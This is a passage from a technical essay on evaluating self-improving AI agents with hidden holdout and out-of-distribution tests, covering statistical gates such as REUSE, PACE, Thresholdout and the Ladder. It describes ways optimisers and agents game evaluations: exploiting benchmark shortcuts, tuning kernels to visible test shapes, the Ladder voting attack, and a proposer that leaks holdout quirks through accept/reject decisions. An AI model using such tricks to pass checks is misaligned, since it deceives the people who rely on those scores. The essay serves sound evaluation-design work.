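Matched copies use the cases more efficiently. The shop takes a hidden request and changes only the currency, in the message, the order record and the label, and leaves the rest alone. Both agents then handle both versions. (The copies are near-copies by construction, so they have to stay hidden along with the originals.) If $R$ is the score on the original cases and $R'$ the score on the changed ones, the part of the candidate's gain that disappears is

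$$\Delta = \big[R(B) - R(A)\big] - \big[R'(B) - R'(A)\big],$$

where $A$ is the incumbent and $B$ the candidate. If the new currency makes the cases harder for both agents to the same degree, that effect cancels out.

*Bad Genius* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure to find shortcuts that work across a whole benchmark. In OfficeQA, which asks questions about US Treasury documents, 95.2% of the lines that state a unit, such as millions, come directly before a table, so an agent can learn to look for the unit just above a table. An ordinary holdout cannot expose this habit, because it helps equally on public and hidden questions, which all use the same files in the same layout. Zhu and colleagues therefore keep the questions, answers and documents the same and change only how the benchmark presents them. The habit is a fault only if the distribution $Q$ that the developer cares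 about includes other documents or formats.

On a synthetic benchmark with known shortcuts, an earlier improvement method scored 18.27% accuracy after the shortcuts were removed, and the method of Zhu and colleagues scored 38.30%. Their result on real programming tasks is less certain. On 21 hidden tasks, the earlier method scored 8.57 points above its starting version. After a change to the formatting of the issues and the order of fields in tool outputs, that gain fell to 3.81 points, a drop of 4.76 points, which is the equivalent of one task.

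AMD's *Evaluate kernels on held-out shapes* (2026) documents a working tool that varies only the array dimensions, or shapes, on which a kernel is tested. Kernels are small programs that run on graphics processors, and the agents rewrite them to make them faster. An agent can tune a kernel to the shapes in the visible tests, and the kernel may then slow down or fail on others. After the agent has finished, a person starts a separate evaluation, which runs the original and optimised kernels on the same new shapes. The tool sorts the results into four groups: both pass, both fail, only the original passes, or only the optimised kernel passes. It also reports how often the optimised kernel is correct where the original was, and how much of the speedup remains. AMD keeps the new shapes out of the code's version history in Git. A coding agent generates these shapes, which may weaken the test because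 another coding agent might also have thought of them.

### Reading the three scores together

Suppose several rounds of changes raise the refund agent's public score from 126 to 144 of 180, a gain of 10 points, and the shop now has 40 OOD cases that differ only in currency. The hidden sets could then show any of these results:

| Pattern | Holdout, of 80 | Gain (95% range) | OOD, of 40 | Gain (95% range) |
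|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public up, holdout flat | 56 → 56 | 0 (−10 to +10) | 28 → 28 | 0 (−14 to +14) |
| Public and holdout up, OOD flat | 56 → 64 | +10 (0 to +20) | 28 → 28 | 0 (−14 to +14) |
| All up | 56 → 64 | +10 (0 to +20) | 28 → 32 | +10 (−4 to +24) |

The ranges assume that the two agents differ on a fifth of the cases. With $w$ cases that only the candidate gets right and $l$ that only the incumbent gets right, the standard error of the gain on $n$ cases is

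$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{w + l - \frac{(w-l)^2}{n}}.$$

When the public score rises and the holdout score stays flat, the agent has probably learned the public cases and little else. However, the range of plausible gains on the holdout only just reaches the 10-point public gain, so a smaller real improvement is still quite possible. This hardly matters for the promotion decision, since the shop has no good evidence that the candidate is better and can keep the incumbent.

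The holdout score rose while the OOD score stayed flat, which suggests that the changes help with today's requests but not with the new currency. The shop could promote the candidate for its current customers and hold off on the new market. However, the 10-point gap between the two gains has a standard error of about 9 points, so 40 cases are too few to show that the gains differ. Narrowing the OOD range to about 5 points either way would take roughly 300 cases.

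If all three scores rise, the improvement probably carries over at least to the one change the shop tested. The holdout result, 12 wins and 4 losses, would be fairly strong evidence, because two equally good agents would produce a result at least that good only 4% of the time. The OOD result, 6 wins and 2 losses, would be much weaker, at 14%. A fault common to all the recordings, such as order records that already list the correct refund, would also make all three scores rise.

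Wahi's system automates one of these readings by issuing a warning whenever the training score rises and the held-out score falls or stays the same. The warning is a reasonable prompt for a closer look, but it would often be wrong on small sets. If a candidate truly gained 5 points and 16 of the shop's 80 holdout cases changed, the warning would appear about 22% of the time.

Wahi's own best evidence has the same difficulty. On the largest set of contract cases, with 81 for training and 19 held out, one round of optimisation raised the training score by 11.1 points and the held-out score by 10.5, a net gain of two held-out cases. Wahi considers such similar gains "unlikely to be coincidence" and would defend a claim of generalisation on this result alone. But if only those two cases changed, the one-sided sign test, which treats each changed case as a coin toss, gives a p-value of $0.5^2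 = 0.25$. If three cases improved and one got worse, it would be 0.31. If none got worse, five would have to improve to bring the p-value below 0.05, a gain of 26 points.

The agreement between the two gains is weaker evidence than it seems. A score on 19 cases moves in steps of 5.3 points, so it will quite often land near any given number, and the other gain comes from cases the optimiser had studied. In Wahi's favour, rerunning an unchanged set typically moved the result by at most one case. Generalisation is plausible here, but two cases are not enough to support it. Wahi is more cautious about the other sets, where the holdout has only four to eight cases, and uses no holdout when a set has fewer than 20 cases.

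### Whether gains carry over to unseen tasks

Several research groups have tested self-improving agents on tasks that were not used to improve them. Most study changes to the harness, meaning the prompts, tools and code around a model whose weights stay fixed.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, found the first pattern in the table. They divided the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 into 45 for improving the harness, 10 for choosing the best version and 34 for the final test. Averaged over three models, the test score was 63.2% both before and after harness evolution. The three models' scores changed by +1.2, 0 and −1.4 points, each equivalent to less than one task. A set of 34 tasks is too small to rule out a gain of a few points, but the scores show no sign of the large gains reported for such methods on the tasks used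 to improve the harness.

Wang and colleagues suspect that many of those reported gains come from repeated attempts. When they allowed every method to use the tests of the tasks being scored, evolving the harness raised the score from 67.6% to 69.7%, while sampling five solutions with the original harness and keeping one that passed reached 82.0%. They also found that revising the harness raised one model's score from 43.3 to 77.5 on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games. The agent revised its harness separately for each game while playing it, so the result shows that an agent can adapt to the game it is playing, but not whether the revised harness would help in another.

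Zhao and colleagues studied what an agent learns from its mistakes. They gave each model a sequence of tasks that it had failed three times in a row, and let it update its memory, skills or harness only after further failures. The model never saw labels or scores. They measured how often the updated agent solved the task it had just failed and how well it did on unseen tasks. The study covers ten models, three methods of self-improvement and four environments. The held-out sets contain 134 household tasks, 100 customer-service tasks, 80 shopping tasks and between 27 and 47 tasks on each of four websites.

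The agents repaired some of their failures, but this seldom helped them on other tasks. On the websites, they solved between 3.5% and 15.4% of the failed tasks on a retry, while most held-out scores ended at or below where they began. Extending the sequence to 800 household tasks didn't help. Some of the drops that Zhao and colleagues report amount to very few tasks. One model's drop from 55.56% to 48.15% on the Reddit tasks is two tasks out of 27, although another's drop from 25.93% to 7.41% is five. The conclusion rests on the same pattern recurring in many combinations of model and method. There were exceptions, such as one model's rise from 21.64 to 32.18 on the shopping tasks.

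Incorrect lessons explain part of the failure. In one example, the agent spent two thirds of its steps searching drawers that did not hold the object it needed, never finished the task, and recorded the exhaustive search as a successful strategy. But even after people removed every incorrect lesson, held-out scores in four of five configurations were no better than without any lessons. The remaining lessons were correct but specific to the tasks they came from.

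Learning from successful runs worked much better than learning from failures and gave the highest final scores on all four websites. However, the successful runs came from tasks the model could already solve and the failures from tasks it could not, so the advantage may come partly from the easier tasks.

The second pattern, with a rising holdout and a flat OOD score, appears in Xia, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RRSI*. They ran four earlier methods and their own on 120 legal tasks, then tested the results on 40 hidden legal tasks and on three other benchmarks of office work:

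| Harness | Legal tasks used for improvement | Hidden legal tasks | Mean of three other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting version | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 |
| Meta-Harness | 93.0 | 89.2 | 40.6 |
| HarnessX | 91.8 | 89.1 | 39.7 |
| AHE | 90.7 | 88.7 | 39.2 |
| TTHE | 91.1 | 88.5 | 38.0 |
| RRSI | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 |

The five methods score within 0.7 points of each other on the hidden legal tasks but differ more widely on the other benchmarks. RRSI limits how many edits a candidate may contain, rejects edits that mention specific tasks or answers, and requires a larger gain from a more expensive candidate. Without these rules, the same search reached 92.8 on the tasks it practised on but only 40.3 on the other benchmarks. This is good evidence that restricting the search helps gains carry over to new tasks. It doesn't show why the earlier methods failed, because the tasks, tools and graders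 all changed together.

Xu and colleagues test agents on new instances of the same game, then on harder instances, and then on different games. Agents improved on new instances of the same difficulty in 16 of 18 combinations of method and game. Harder instances sometimes reversed the ranking of the methods. Practice on one puzzle game helped agents with a second, but practice on the second made them worse at the first. In 8 of the 18 combinations, agents also did worse on tasks they had already met. *SEAGym* (Zheng, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared three methods on validation tasks, unseen tasks of the same kind and tasks from new subjects, and only one method improved on all of them. In *Verify Smarter, Evolve Further* (2026), two earlier methods scored below the starting harness in half of 24 held-out comparisons, by about ten points at worst.

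Other results are more encouraging. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) reports gains on all its held-out benchmarks, with some of the largest in weather forecasting, a subject absent from the tasks that guided the improvement. *HarnessCompass* (2026) describes a harness that was improved on 50 programming tasks with one model, then run unchanged with another company's model. The second model's score rose from 68.0% to 76.0% on the 50 tasks and from 70.2% to 73.6% on 450 hidden ones. The larger rise on the 50 tasks may mean some changes suit those tasks in particular, but it amounts to only four tasks. The gain on the hidden tasks is about 15 tasks, which makes it better evidence than most of the holdout results above.

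## The case for revealing very little from a reused holdout

Most of these studies scored hidden tasks only to check whether gains carried over, and the results did not affect what the agent tried next. The refund shop uses its 80 holdout cases to decide promotions, so their results affect later candidates.

A holdout can lose its independence even if none of its labels are revealed. Meiklejohn (2026), in *The Holdout Is a One-Way Door*, gives the example of a program that recognises songs in concert recordings. The developer runs it on the holdout, learns that it often confuses two songs, adds a feature that measures rhythm, and runs the holdout again. The hidden result has influenced the program's design, although the program never trained on a hidden label. The same happens when an agent reads an evaluation report before proposing the next candidate, or when an employee reads the report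 and passes on a suggestion. Meiklejohn's rule is that the held-out recordings can still be used for debugging or for an unrelated question, but they no longer give independent evidence about this program or its descendants.

People who take this problem most seriously want a guarantee that holds for every proposer, however capable it is and whatever it does with the results. Such a guarantee is attractive for self-improving agents because experience with today's proposers may be a poor guide to more capable ones.

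### Where false promotions come from

Picking the best of several candidates and testing over many rounds, two of the three sources that Sun and colleagues list, would remain problems even if the shop had fresh cases for every test. If 20 candidates are no better than the incumbent and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. The Bonferroni correction addresses both problems by dividing the permitted error rate by the number of tests, so each of the 20 candidates would have to pass at the 0.25% level instead of 5%.

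Adaptation to earlier results is harder to correct for, because Bonferroni assumes that nobody used the holdout to choose the candidates. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that breaks this assumption. Suppose every holdout case has one of two answers, refund or refuse. The proposer submits 80 candidates that follow arbitrary rules, such as refunding whenever the digits of the order number have an even sum. Each candidate gets about half the cases right. The proposer discards those that scored below half and combines the rest by majority vote into a final candidate. Each remaining rule matches the correct holdout answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. The final candidate will score about 70% on the 80 holdout cases but do no better than chance on new requests.

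The proposer in this attack never sees a hidden case and needs only a yes or no on whether each candidate scored at least half. Limiting the feedback to a yes or no is therefore not enough. The evaluator also has to return a yes rarely and account for what each yes reveals.

### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

This kind of overfitting can happen without an attacker. *The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulated an analyst following a common routine. The training set and the holdout each had 10,000 records with 10,000 attributes, and the labels were coin tosses. The analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the training set, kept those whose correlation also showed up in the holdout, and combined 500 of them into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the holdout, although no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. The score was inflated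 because the analyst had used the same holdout to choose the attributes and to test the classifier.

Dwork and colleagues' remedy is a program called Thresholdout, which controls the analyst's access to the holdout. The analyst submits a statistic, such as a classifier's accuracy, and Thresholdout computes it on both the training set and the holdout. If the two values differ by less than a threshold (0.04 in the experiment) plus a little random noise, it returns the training value. The analyst already knows that value, so the reply reveals only that the holdout value is close to it. If the difference is larger, Thresholdout returns the holdout value with noise added. The method comes from differential privacy, a way of releasing statistics so that changing any one record barely changes the probability of any reply.

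With Thresholdout in place, the analyst no longer overfitted to the holdout, and the reported accuracy was off by at most about 4 points. In a second experiment, where 20 attributes carried information about the label, the analyst still found a good classifier. The number of questions Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, because most of its replies reveal almost nothing about the holdout. However, the number of times the training set and the holdout may disagree grows only quadratically.

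A companion paper, *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015), gives a second argument that doesn't require adding noise. If everything the evaluator has reported so far fits into $k$ bits, there are at most $2^k$ possible histories of reports, so a given proposer has at most $2^k$ possible next candidates. If a test misleads with probability $\beta$ for a candidate chosen without using the holdout, the probability that it misleads for at least one of these possible candidates is at most $2^k\beta$.

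For the refund shop, a pass rate on 80 cases has 81 possible values. Ten rounds of pass rates therefore have $81^{10}$, or about $10^{19}$, possible histories, and no realistic test has an error small enough to remain useful when multiplied by that number. Ten rounds of yes-or-no answers have only 1,024 possible histories, or 56 if at most two of the answers are yes.

Blum and Hardt's Ladder applies this argument to the leaderboards of machine-learning competitions. When a competitor submits predictions, the Ladder reports the new score only if it beats their previous best by a fixed step $\eta$, and rounds it to a multiple of $\eta$. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so the Ladder can report only about $1/\eta$ new ones however many submissions arrive, which keeps the history short. The worst-case error grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions,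 rather than with the square root as on an ordinary leaderboard.

Blum and Hardt tried their voting attack on 4,000 hidden labels. Under the rules of Kaggle, a company that runs such competitions, random guesses looked much better than they were. Under the Ladder, the bias stayed small, about what one would expect from the luckiest of that many random submissions. Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 submissions from a real Kaggle competition, and the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle had. This shows that the Ladder does little damage to an honest contest, but this contest had little overfitting to prevent. Blum and Hardt point out that competitors who only check whether a new submission clearly beats their best are more or less running the Ladder themselves. This may be one reason why reuse often does less harm than the theory allows.

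The Ladder's proven error bound is too loose to decide promotions. With 10,000 cases and 200 submissions, the bound still allows an error of about 15 percentage points at 95% confidence, even with the best choice of $\eta$. Most changes to an agent improve its score by far less than that.

### Counting the possible histories

REUSE, the method of Sun and colleagues, tests only whether each promotion is a real improvement and does not try to report accurate scores. It returns only its decision to the proposer, as the number of the promoted candidate or zero if it rejected them all. The guarantee assumes that the holdout is an independent sample from the task distribution $Q$ that played no part in setting up the search, and that the proposer receives no information about the holdout except these decisions.

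If everything else that influences the proposer is fixed, including its public data, starting version and random choices, then the sequence of past decisions determines the incumbent and the next candidates. With one candidate per round, four sequences could precede round 3: two rejections, two promotions, or one of each in either order. Each sequence leads to one comparison, and because the sequences can be listed without looking at the holdout, an ordinary statistical test of each comparison is valid. The comparison that actually takes place is one of these four, so if the evaluator sets the error rate of each test low enough to cover all four, the test remains valid however the proposer reached that comparison.

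The test is the same sign test as before. If the candidate wins $n_+$ of the $M$ cases on which the two versions differ, its p-value is

$$\pi(n_+, M) = \Pr\big[\mathrm{Bin}(M, \tfrac12) \ge n_+\big].$$

Next comes the count. Suppose there are $K$ candidates in each round, and that $p$ promotions have happened before round $t$. Those promotions can fall in the $t-1$ earlier rounds in $\binom{t-1}{p}$ ways, and each could have gone to any of $K$ candidates, so there are $\binom{t-1}{p}K^p$ possible histories. Each leads to $K$ comparisons. REUSE gives every one of them its own budget for error:

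$$\delta_{t,p} = \frac{w_t\, v_p}{K^{p+1}\binom{t-1}{p}}\,\alpha, \qquad w_t = \frac{1}{t(t+1)}, \qquad v_p = \frac{1}{(p+1)(p+2)}.$$

The weights $w_t$ spread the total error $\alpha$ over the rounds and the weights $v_p$ spread it over the number of promotions. Each set of weights adds up to 1 over an endless run, so nobody has to decide in advance how long the search will last. Adding the budgets of all comparisons cancels the count:

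$$\sum_{t\ge1}\sum_{p=0}^{t-1}\binom{t-1}{p}K^p\cdot K\,\delta_{t,p} = \alpha\sum_{t\ge1}w_t\sum_{p=0}^{t-1}v_p \le \alpha.$$

With probability at least $1-\alpha$, every promotion in the run is therefore a true improvement. The factor $w_t$ accounts for repeated testing, one factor of $K$ for picking the best of several candidates, and $\binom{t-1}{p}K^p$ for adaptation.

With $\alpha = 0.05$, suppose half of each budget goes to the test and the other half to a lower bound on how much the agent has improved, which the evaluator also hides from the proposer. In round 1 with one candidate, $w_1$ and $v_0$ are both 1/2, so the budget is 0.0125 and the test's significance level is 0.00625. A candidate with seven wins and no losses fails because its p-value is 1/128, or about 0.0078, but one with eight wins and no losses passes with a p-value of 1/256, or about 0.0039.

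In round 10 after two promotions, $w_{10}$ is 1/110, $v_2$ is 1/12, and there are 36 possible histories. The test's share of the budget falls to about $5.3\times10^{-7}$, so a candidate needs 21 wins without a loss. With eight candidates per round, the share shrinks by another factor of $8^3 = 512$, and a candidate needs 30 wins. Promotions use up the budget much faster than rounds do. With one candidate per round and no promotions, a candidate needs only 14 wins without a loss in round 10 and 22 in round 200.

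Some gates need a high bar of this sort because their decisions alone can leak enough about the holdout to let a worthless change pass. Sun and colleagues show this by constructing a proposer that sees only the decisions and still defeats gates whose bar rises too slowly. It attaches a meaningless quirk to a small real improvement, sized so that the candidate passes only if the quirk happens to raise its holdout score. Each promotion therefore reveals one quirk that raises the score. After enough promotions, the proposer combines these quirks in one candidate that brings no real improvement, and the gate promotes it. The proof covers gates that compare a standardised gain with a preset threshold, on tests with graded scores, so it doesn't settle what every pass/fail test requires.

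### What this would cost the refund shop

Eighty cases are too few for this method. The incumbent gets 56 of them right, so no candidate can win more than 24, and the 30 wins required in the last example are impossible. Even with one candidate per round, the shop could make at most two promotions, assuming that a version always gives the same result on the same case. The first requires a lead of at least 8 cases and the second a lead of at least 11. At most 5 failures would then remain, and a third promotion would need a lead of at least 13.

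The result with 12 wins and 4 losses looked fairly strong as a single test, but it would fail in round 1 with its p-value of 0.038. To pass with 16 changed cases, the candidate would have to win 14, a gain of 15 percentage points.

Sun and colleagues give a formula for roughly the smallest true improvement that a holdout of $n$ cases can reliably detect:

$$\Delta_{\min} = \sqrt{\frac{2d\,\ln(2/\delta_{t,p})}{n}},$$

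where $d$ is the share of cases on which the two versions differ. If they differ on a fifth of all cases and the true gain is 5 points, the shop would need about 800 cases in round 1. It would need about 2,300 in round 10 after two promotions, or 3,300 with eight candidates per round. Because of the logarithm, the cost of reuse grows slowly once the holdout is reasonably large. A company with thousands of labelled cases could afford REUSE for a long search, and a shop with 80 can't really afford it at all.

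### The Covertype experiment

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on Covertype, a dataset for predicting the type of forest from features such as elevation and soil. In each of 200 rounds, a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, proposed up to eight changes to the settings of a program that fits a classifier. Each method had 30 runs with a reused holdout of 2,000 cases and 30 with one of 10,000. A separate sample of 50,000 cases, which no method could access, stood in for the truth. The optimism gap is the final improvement measured on the reused holdout minus the improvement on that sample. Improvements and gaps are in percentage points:

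| Method | Final gain, 2,000 cases | False / all promotions | Gap | Final gain, 10,000 cases | False / all promotions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of eight | 7.04 | 75 / 390 | 0.43 | 7.19 | 71 / 426 | 0.15 |
| SICA-style | 6.36 | 72 / 370 | 0.34 | 6.56 | 62 / 376 | 0.14 |
| DGM-style | 3.89 | 34 / 193 | 0.06 | 4.03 | 18 / 217 | 0.01 |
| Elite | 6.72 | 89 / 429 | 0.47 | 6.85 | 59 / 410 | 0.16 |
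| Niche-elite | 6.46 | 71 / 370 | 0.40 | 6.37 | 44 / 373 | 0.13 |
| PACE-style | 6.45 | 4 / 193 | 0.31 | 7.23 | 3 / 243 | 0.10 |
| Bonferroni-style | 2.35 | 0 / 38 | 0.21 | 6.90 | 0 / 194 | 0.10 |
| REUSE | 7.02 | 0 / 97 | 0.05 | 7.19 | 0 / 177 | 0.06 |

The first five methods promote whichever candidate has the highest score. They differ in how they choose the version to edit and in which earlier results they show the proposer. The PACE-style method tests each candidate at the 5% significance level, and the Bonferroni-style method divides that 5% among all 1,600 possible tests in a run. (DGM is the Darwin Gödel Machine.)

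REUSE made no false promotions and finished level with the best of the other methods, despite its demanding bar for promotion. With 2,000 cases, the tighter of two versions of its lower bound on the total improvement averaged 3.1 points, compared with an actual gain of 7.02. The bound was correct in all 60 runs.

The results are limited evidence for withholding scores, because the Bonferroni-style method also made no false promotions, even though its proposer saw every holdout score. The experiment therefore doesn't show that counting histories prevented any false promotion that an ordinary correction would have allowed.

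Much of REUSE's large advantage over the Bonferroni-style method with 2,000 cases probably came from its different way of searching. Its proposer kept a draft, improved it on the public data, and submitted it to the holdout only when it was clearly ahead on that data, so several small gains could add up to one large enough to pass. In a later check with ten new runs, it used about four holdout tests per run. When Sun and colleagues instead tested a direct edit of the incumbent in every round, REUSE made only 30 promotions in 30 runs with 2,000 cases, compared with 38 for the Bonferroni-style method. With 10,000 cases, it made 100, compared with 194.

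False promotions also did little damage here. In the runs with 2,000 cases, almost one in five best-of-eight promotions was false, and the worst cost 0.89 points, yet best-of-eight finished 0.02 points ahead of REUSE. Its optimism gap was under half a point after 200 rounds of reuse. Someone who cares only about the final score might reasonably conclude that the statistics were not worth the trouble. The case for REUSE is stronger where each promotion puts a new version in front of customers, because every version then matters.

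The experiment also differs greatly from a self-improving agent. The proposer could change only a handful of settings and was too weak to carry out attacks like those above, and a fitted classifier always gives the same answer on the same case. The true gains were also estimated from a finite sample. If two classifiers disagree on 5% of cases, the standard error of their difference in accuracy on 50,000 cases is 0.1 points, so some promotions with gains near zero may have been measured with the wrong sign. This is unlikely to affect REUSE's results, because its smallest measured gain was 0.34 points.

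### Cheaper guarantees

*PACE* controls the error of each decision but gives no guarantee for the run as a whole. Its test works like a bet in which the evaluator starts with a stake of 1 and goes through the cases in sequence. The stake grows by half whenever the candidate wins a case that the incumbent loses, and shrinks by half when the reverse happens. If the candidate is no better, the stake does not grow on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The evaluator promotes the candidate when the stake reaches 20 and can stop there, which saves evaluations. With the shop's 12 wins and 4 losses, the stake would end at 8.1 and the evaluator would reject the candidate, unless enough of the wins came early for the stake to reach 20 first.

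In one experiment, small Qwen models worked on school mathematics problems, with 40 reused cases and one planted change that helped. A rule that kept every candidate with a higher score made about three promotions per run, of which 30% to 42% were false. PACE promoted only the planted change. In a second experiment, no large improvement was available and the model's answers varied from run to run. The higher-score rule made 13 to 21 promotions per run, at least 72% of them false, and the weakest model lost 4.9 points. PACE made fewer than one promotion per run. These results rest on three to five runs per setting, and an ordinary paired test with a fixed number of cases did about as well as PACE, so they mostly show that the higher-score rule works badly.

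PACE treats the effect of reuse as an empirical question. The Covertype results give that position some support, because the PACE-style method, a fixed-sample relative of PACE, made only 7 false promotions out of 436. But a 5% error rate per candidate allows up to ten false promotions on average over 200 useless candidates, and the 5% limit assumes that the candidate was not fitted to the holdout.

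The other way to avoid counting histories is to use new cases. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, freeze each candidate before drawing the data that will confirm it, so earlier results can't have fitted the candidate to those data. Their method, SGM, still spreads one error budget over the whole run, for instance by giving the $k$th test $\alpha/[k(k+1)]$. The number of wins in a row that each rule requires, with $\alpha = 0.05$ and one test of each candidate per round, shows what reuse costs:

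| Rule | Round 1 | Round 10, after two promotions |
|---|---|---|
| PACE | 8 | 8 |
| SGM, new cases for every test | 6 | 12 |
| REUSE, one candidate | 8 | 21 |
| REUSE, eight candidates | 11 | 30 |

New cases are expensive, and drawing a new random sample from the same pool only partly replaces them. Wu and colleagues prove that this is valid for measuring the candidate's average result on the pool. But if the agent has overfitted to the pool, the test will correctly show an improvement there that doesn't carry over to new customers.

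Wu and colleagues used such a pool of about 50,000 images to test changes to an image classifier. The first candidate gained 11.9 points on 25,000 draws, and SGM accepted it. The second had gained 0.4 points on the development data, but among the draws where the result changed, it won 401 and lost 405, so SGM rejected it. On a separate set of 12,804 images, they later measured gains of 12.0 and 0.04 points. Two decisions are too few to estimate an error rate. They now class their earlier 40-round run as exploratory because its records don't show that the accepted changes met the test.

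Their simulations show more clearly how many useful changes a run-wide guarantee can lose. In one set, where the larger improvements were still fairly small, testing each candidate at 5% led to at least one false promotion in 3.95% of runs, and SGM cut this to 0.15%. But SGM also accepted only 0.32 useful changes per run instead of 1.30. Nearly all the false promotions it prevented were of changes that had no effect. Some of the lost improvements were due to the particular test and not to the budget. Even so, losing three quarters of the useful changes to avoid mostly harmless ones looks like a bad tradeoff, unless promoting a change has substantial downsides even when the change itself is harmless.

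### Whether a yes or no is enough

One objection is that a proposer can't improve an agent if the only feedback is "rejected". That doesn't show whether the candidate was worse, slightly better but without enough evidence to confirm it, or good at everything except one kind of request.

The reply is that the proposer should learn from the public set. In the Covertype experiment, REUSE's proposer saw its accuracy on 20,000 public cases, its error rates on 14 subsets of them, and the public results of its earlier proposals. It did about as well as proposers that also saw the holdout scores. The refund agent can also study all its public failures. I.i.d. sampling helps because a type of request that makes up 5% of the total will almost certainly appear among 180 public cases, though a type that makes up 1% will be missing 16% of the time.

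The shop could also reveal more, but it would then need stronger evidence to promote a candidate. Suppose the evaluator returned the holdout pass rate each round, rounded to the nearest 10%. The rate would have 11 possible values, so by round 10 there would be $11^9$ times as many histories to cover. A single candidate after two promotions would then need 52 wins without a loss instead of 21. For almost any holdout of realistic size, the shop would do better to use those cases to enlarge the public set.

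The reply works less well for the OOD cases. If the agent mishandles the new currency and no public case involves that currency, the proposer can't work out from a rejection what went wrong. The shop can move some of the currency cases into the public set for the agent to study, but it will then need a different change, one the agent has not seen, for its OOD test.

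## The case that reuse does little harm

Blum and Hardt showed how badly a proposer could overfit a reused holdout if it tried to, but not how often this happens unintentionally. Machine-learning researchers have tuned models against the same public test sets for years, and their results provide evidence on that question.

### Image benchmarks and Kaggle competitions

By 2019, researchers had been comparing their models on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled photographs, for almost ten years. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for each. They drew images from the original sources, repeated the original selection procedures, and ran a decade's worth of models on the old and new sets. Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

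This looks like overfitting, but there are other possible causes. Recht and colleagues split the change in a model's error rate $L$ into three parts:

$$L_S - L_{S'} = \underbrace{(L_S - L_{\mathcal D})}_{\text{adaptivity}} + \underbrace{(L_{\mathcal D} - L_{\mathcal D'})}_{\text{distribution}} + \underbrace{(L_{\mathcal D'} - L_{S'})}_{\text{sampling}},$$

where $S$ and $S'$ are the old and new test sets and $\mathcal D$ and $\mathcal D'$ are the distributions they came from. Sampling error is only about one point with the 10,000 new ImageNet images. To separate the other two parts, Recht and colleagues compared models of different ages. If adaptivity caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most, because they came after the most rounds of tuning on the same images.

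The best models lost less accuracy on the new test sets than weaker models did. On CIFAR-10, an early method fell from 85.6% to 73.1%, while the best model fell only from 98.4% to 95.5%. Each point of accuracy gained on the old test set corresponded to a gain on the new one of about 1.7 points for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 points for ImageNet. The ranking of the models hardly changed.

Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) traces part of this difference to how they selected the images. They had matched the new ImageNet images to the old ones by selection frequency, the share of people who agreed that an image fitted its label. Measurements of this share are imprecise, so an image can qualify because its raters happened to be generous. Part of the drop in accuracy therefore has a cause unrelated to reuse.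 However, harder images also tend to widen the differences in accuracy between models, which could hide a small amount of overfitting among the newest models.

Kaggle's competitions avoid this difficulty because their two test sets usually come from one random split. Contestants submit predictions for every test case but see only their score on the public part during the competition. The private part decides the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. Among those scored by accuracy, the largest had 35,247 submissions and about 249,000 public cases.

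In most of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average difference between the public and private scores was under two points, and it was negative about as often as positive. The top submissions overfit somewhat more. In one large competition, the public scores of the top tenth were about one point too high. Statistical tests also showed more discrepancies than random splitting would produce, so there was probably a small amount of overfitting.

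Five competitions had larger differences. One had a split that wasn't random, one drew its roughly 4,000 cases from only seven people, and the other three had a public or private set of 90 to 209 cases. Roelofs and colleagues treat these five as outliers and suggest at least 10,000 test cases as a reasonable minimum. With only 80 holdout cases, the refund shop resembles the outliers, so the smaller differences in the other competitions offer little reassurance about its own holdout.

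*Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a physics competition with close to 2,000 participants in which one team adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score, much as a self-improvement loop does. The team led the public ranking and finished eighth on the private one, which is still a very good result in a contest that large.

### Strategies that fit into a few tokens

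Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) test one explanation for these results in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*. A researcher may look at hundreds of scores, but the final strategy is often a short list of familiar choices, such as a type of model and a few training settings. If an expert who never saw the scores can rebuild the model from a short description, that description can contain little information about the quirks of particular test cases.

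The mathematics is the same counting of possible messages that Dwork and colleagues used. Before anyone looks at the validation set (the reused hidden cases), fix a finite set $\mathcal M$ of possible messages and a way of turning each message $m$ into a model $h_m$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every one of these models satisfies

$$\big|\hat R(h_m) - R(h_m)\big| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|\mathcal M|/\delta)}{2n}},$$

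where $\hat R$ is its error on the $n$ validation cases and $R$ its true error. The bound covers all the messages at once, so it doesn't matter how anyone chose among them.

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, messages of up to 32 tokens, 5,000 cases and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is about 20 percentage points, which is too loose to be useful. Bertran and colleagues point out that the bound treats every string of tokens as equally likely, while real descriptions come from a much smaller set. They therefore use the number of tokens as a rough measure of complexity and rely on experiments.

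Their experiments give three roles to copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus. The explorer repeatedly edits a training program, trains a model and receives its validation score. The compressor reads the explorer's records and writes a prompt of at most 32 or 64 tokens. The reproducer gets only this prompt and the training data, and has to build the model without any validation feedback. Each time the explorer set a new record, the researchers tested whether a reproducer could match it:

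| Dataset | Task | Validation size | Records reproduced from 32 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folktables | predict income from census data | 50,000 | 4 of 4 |
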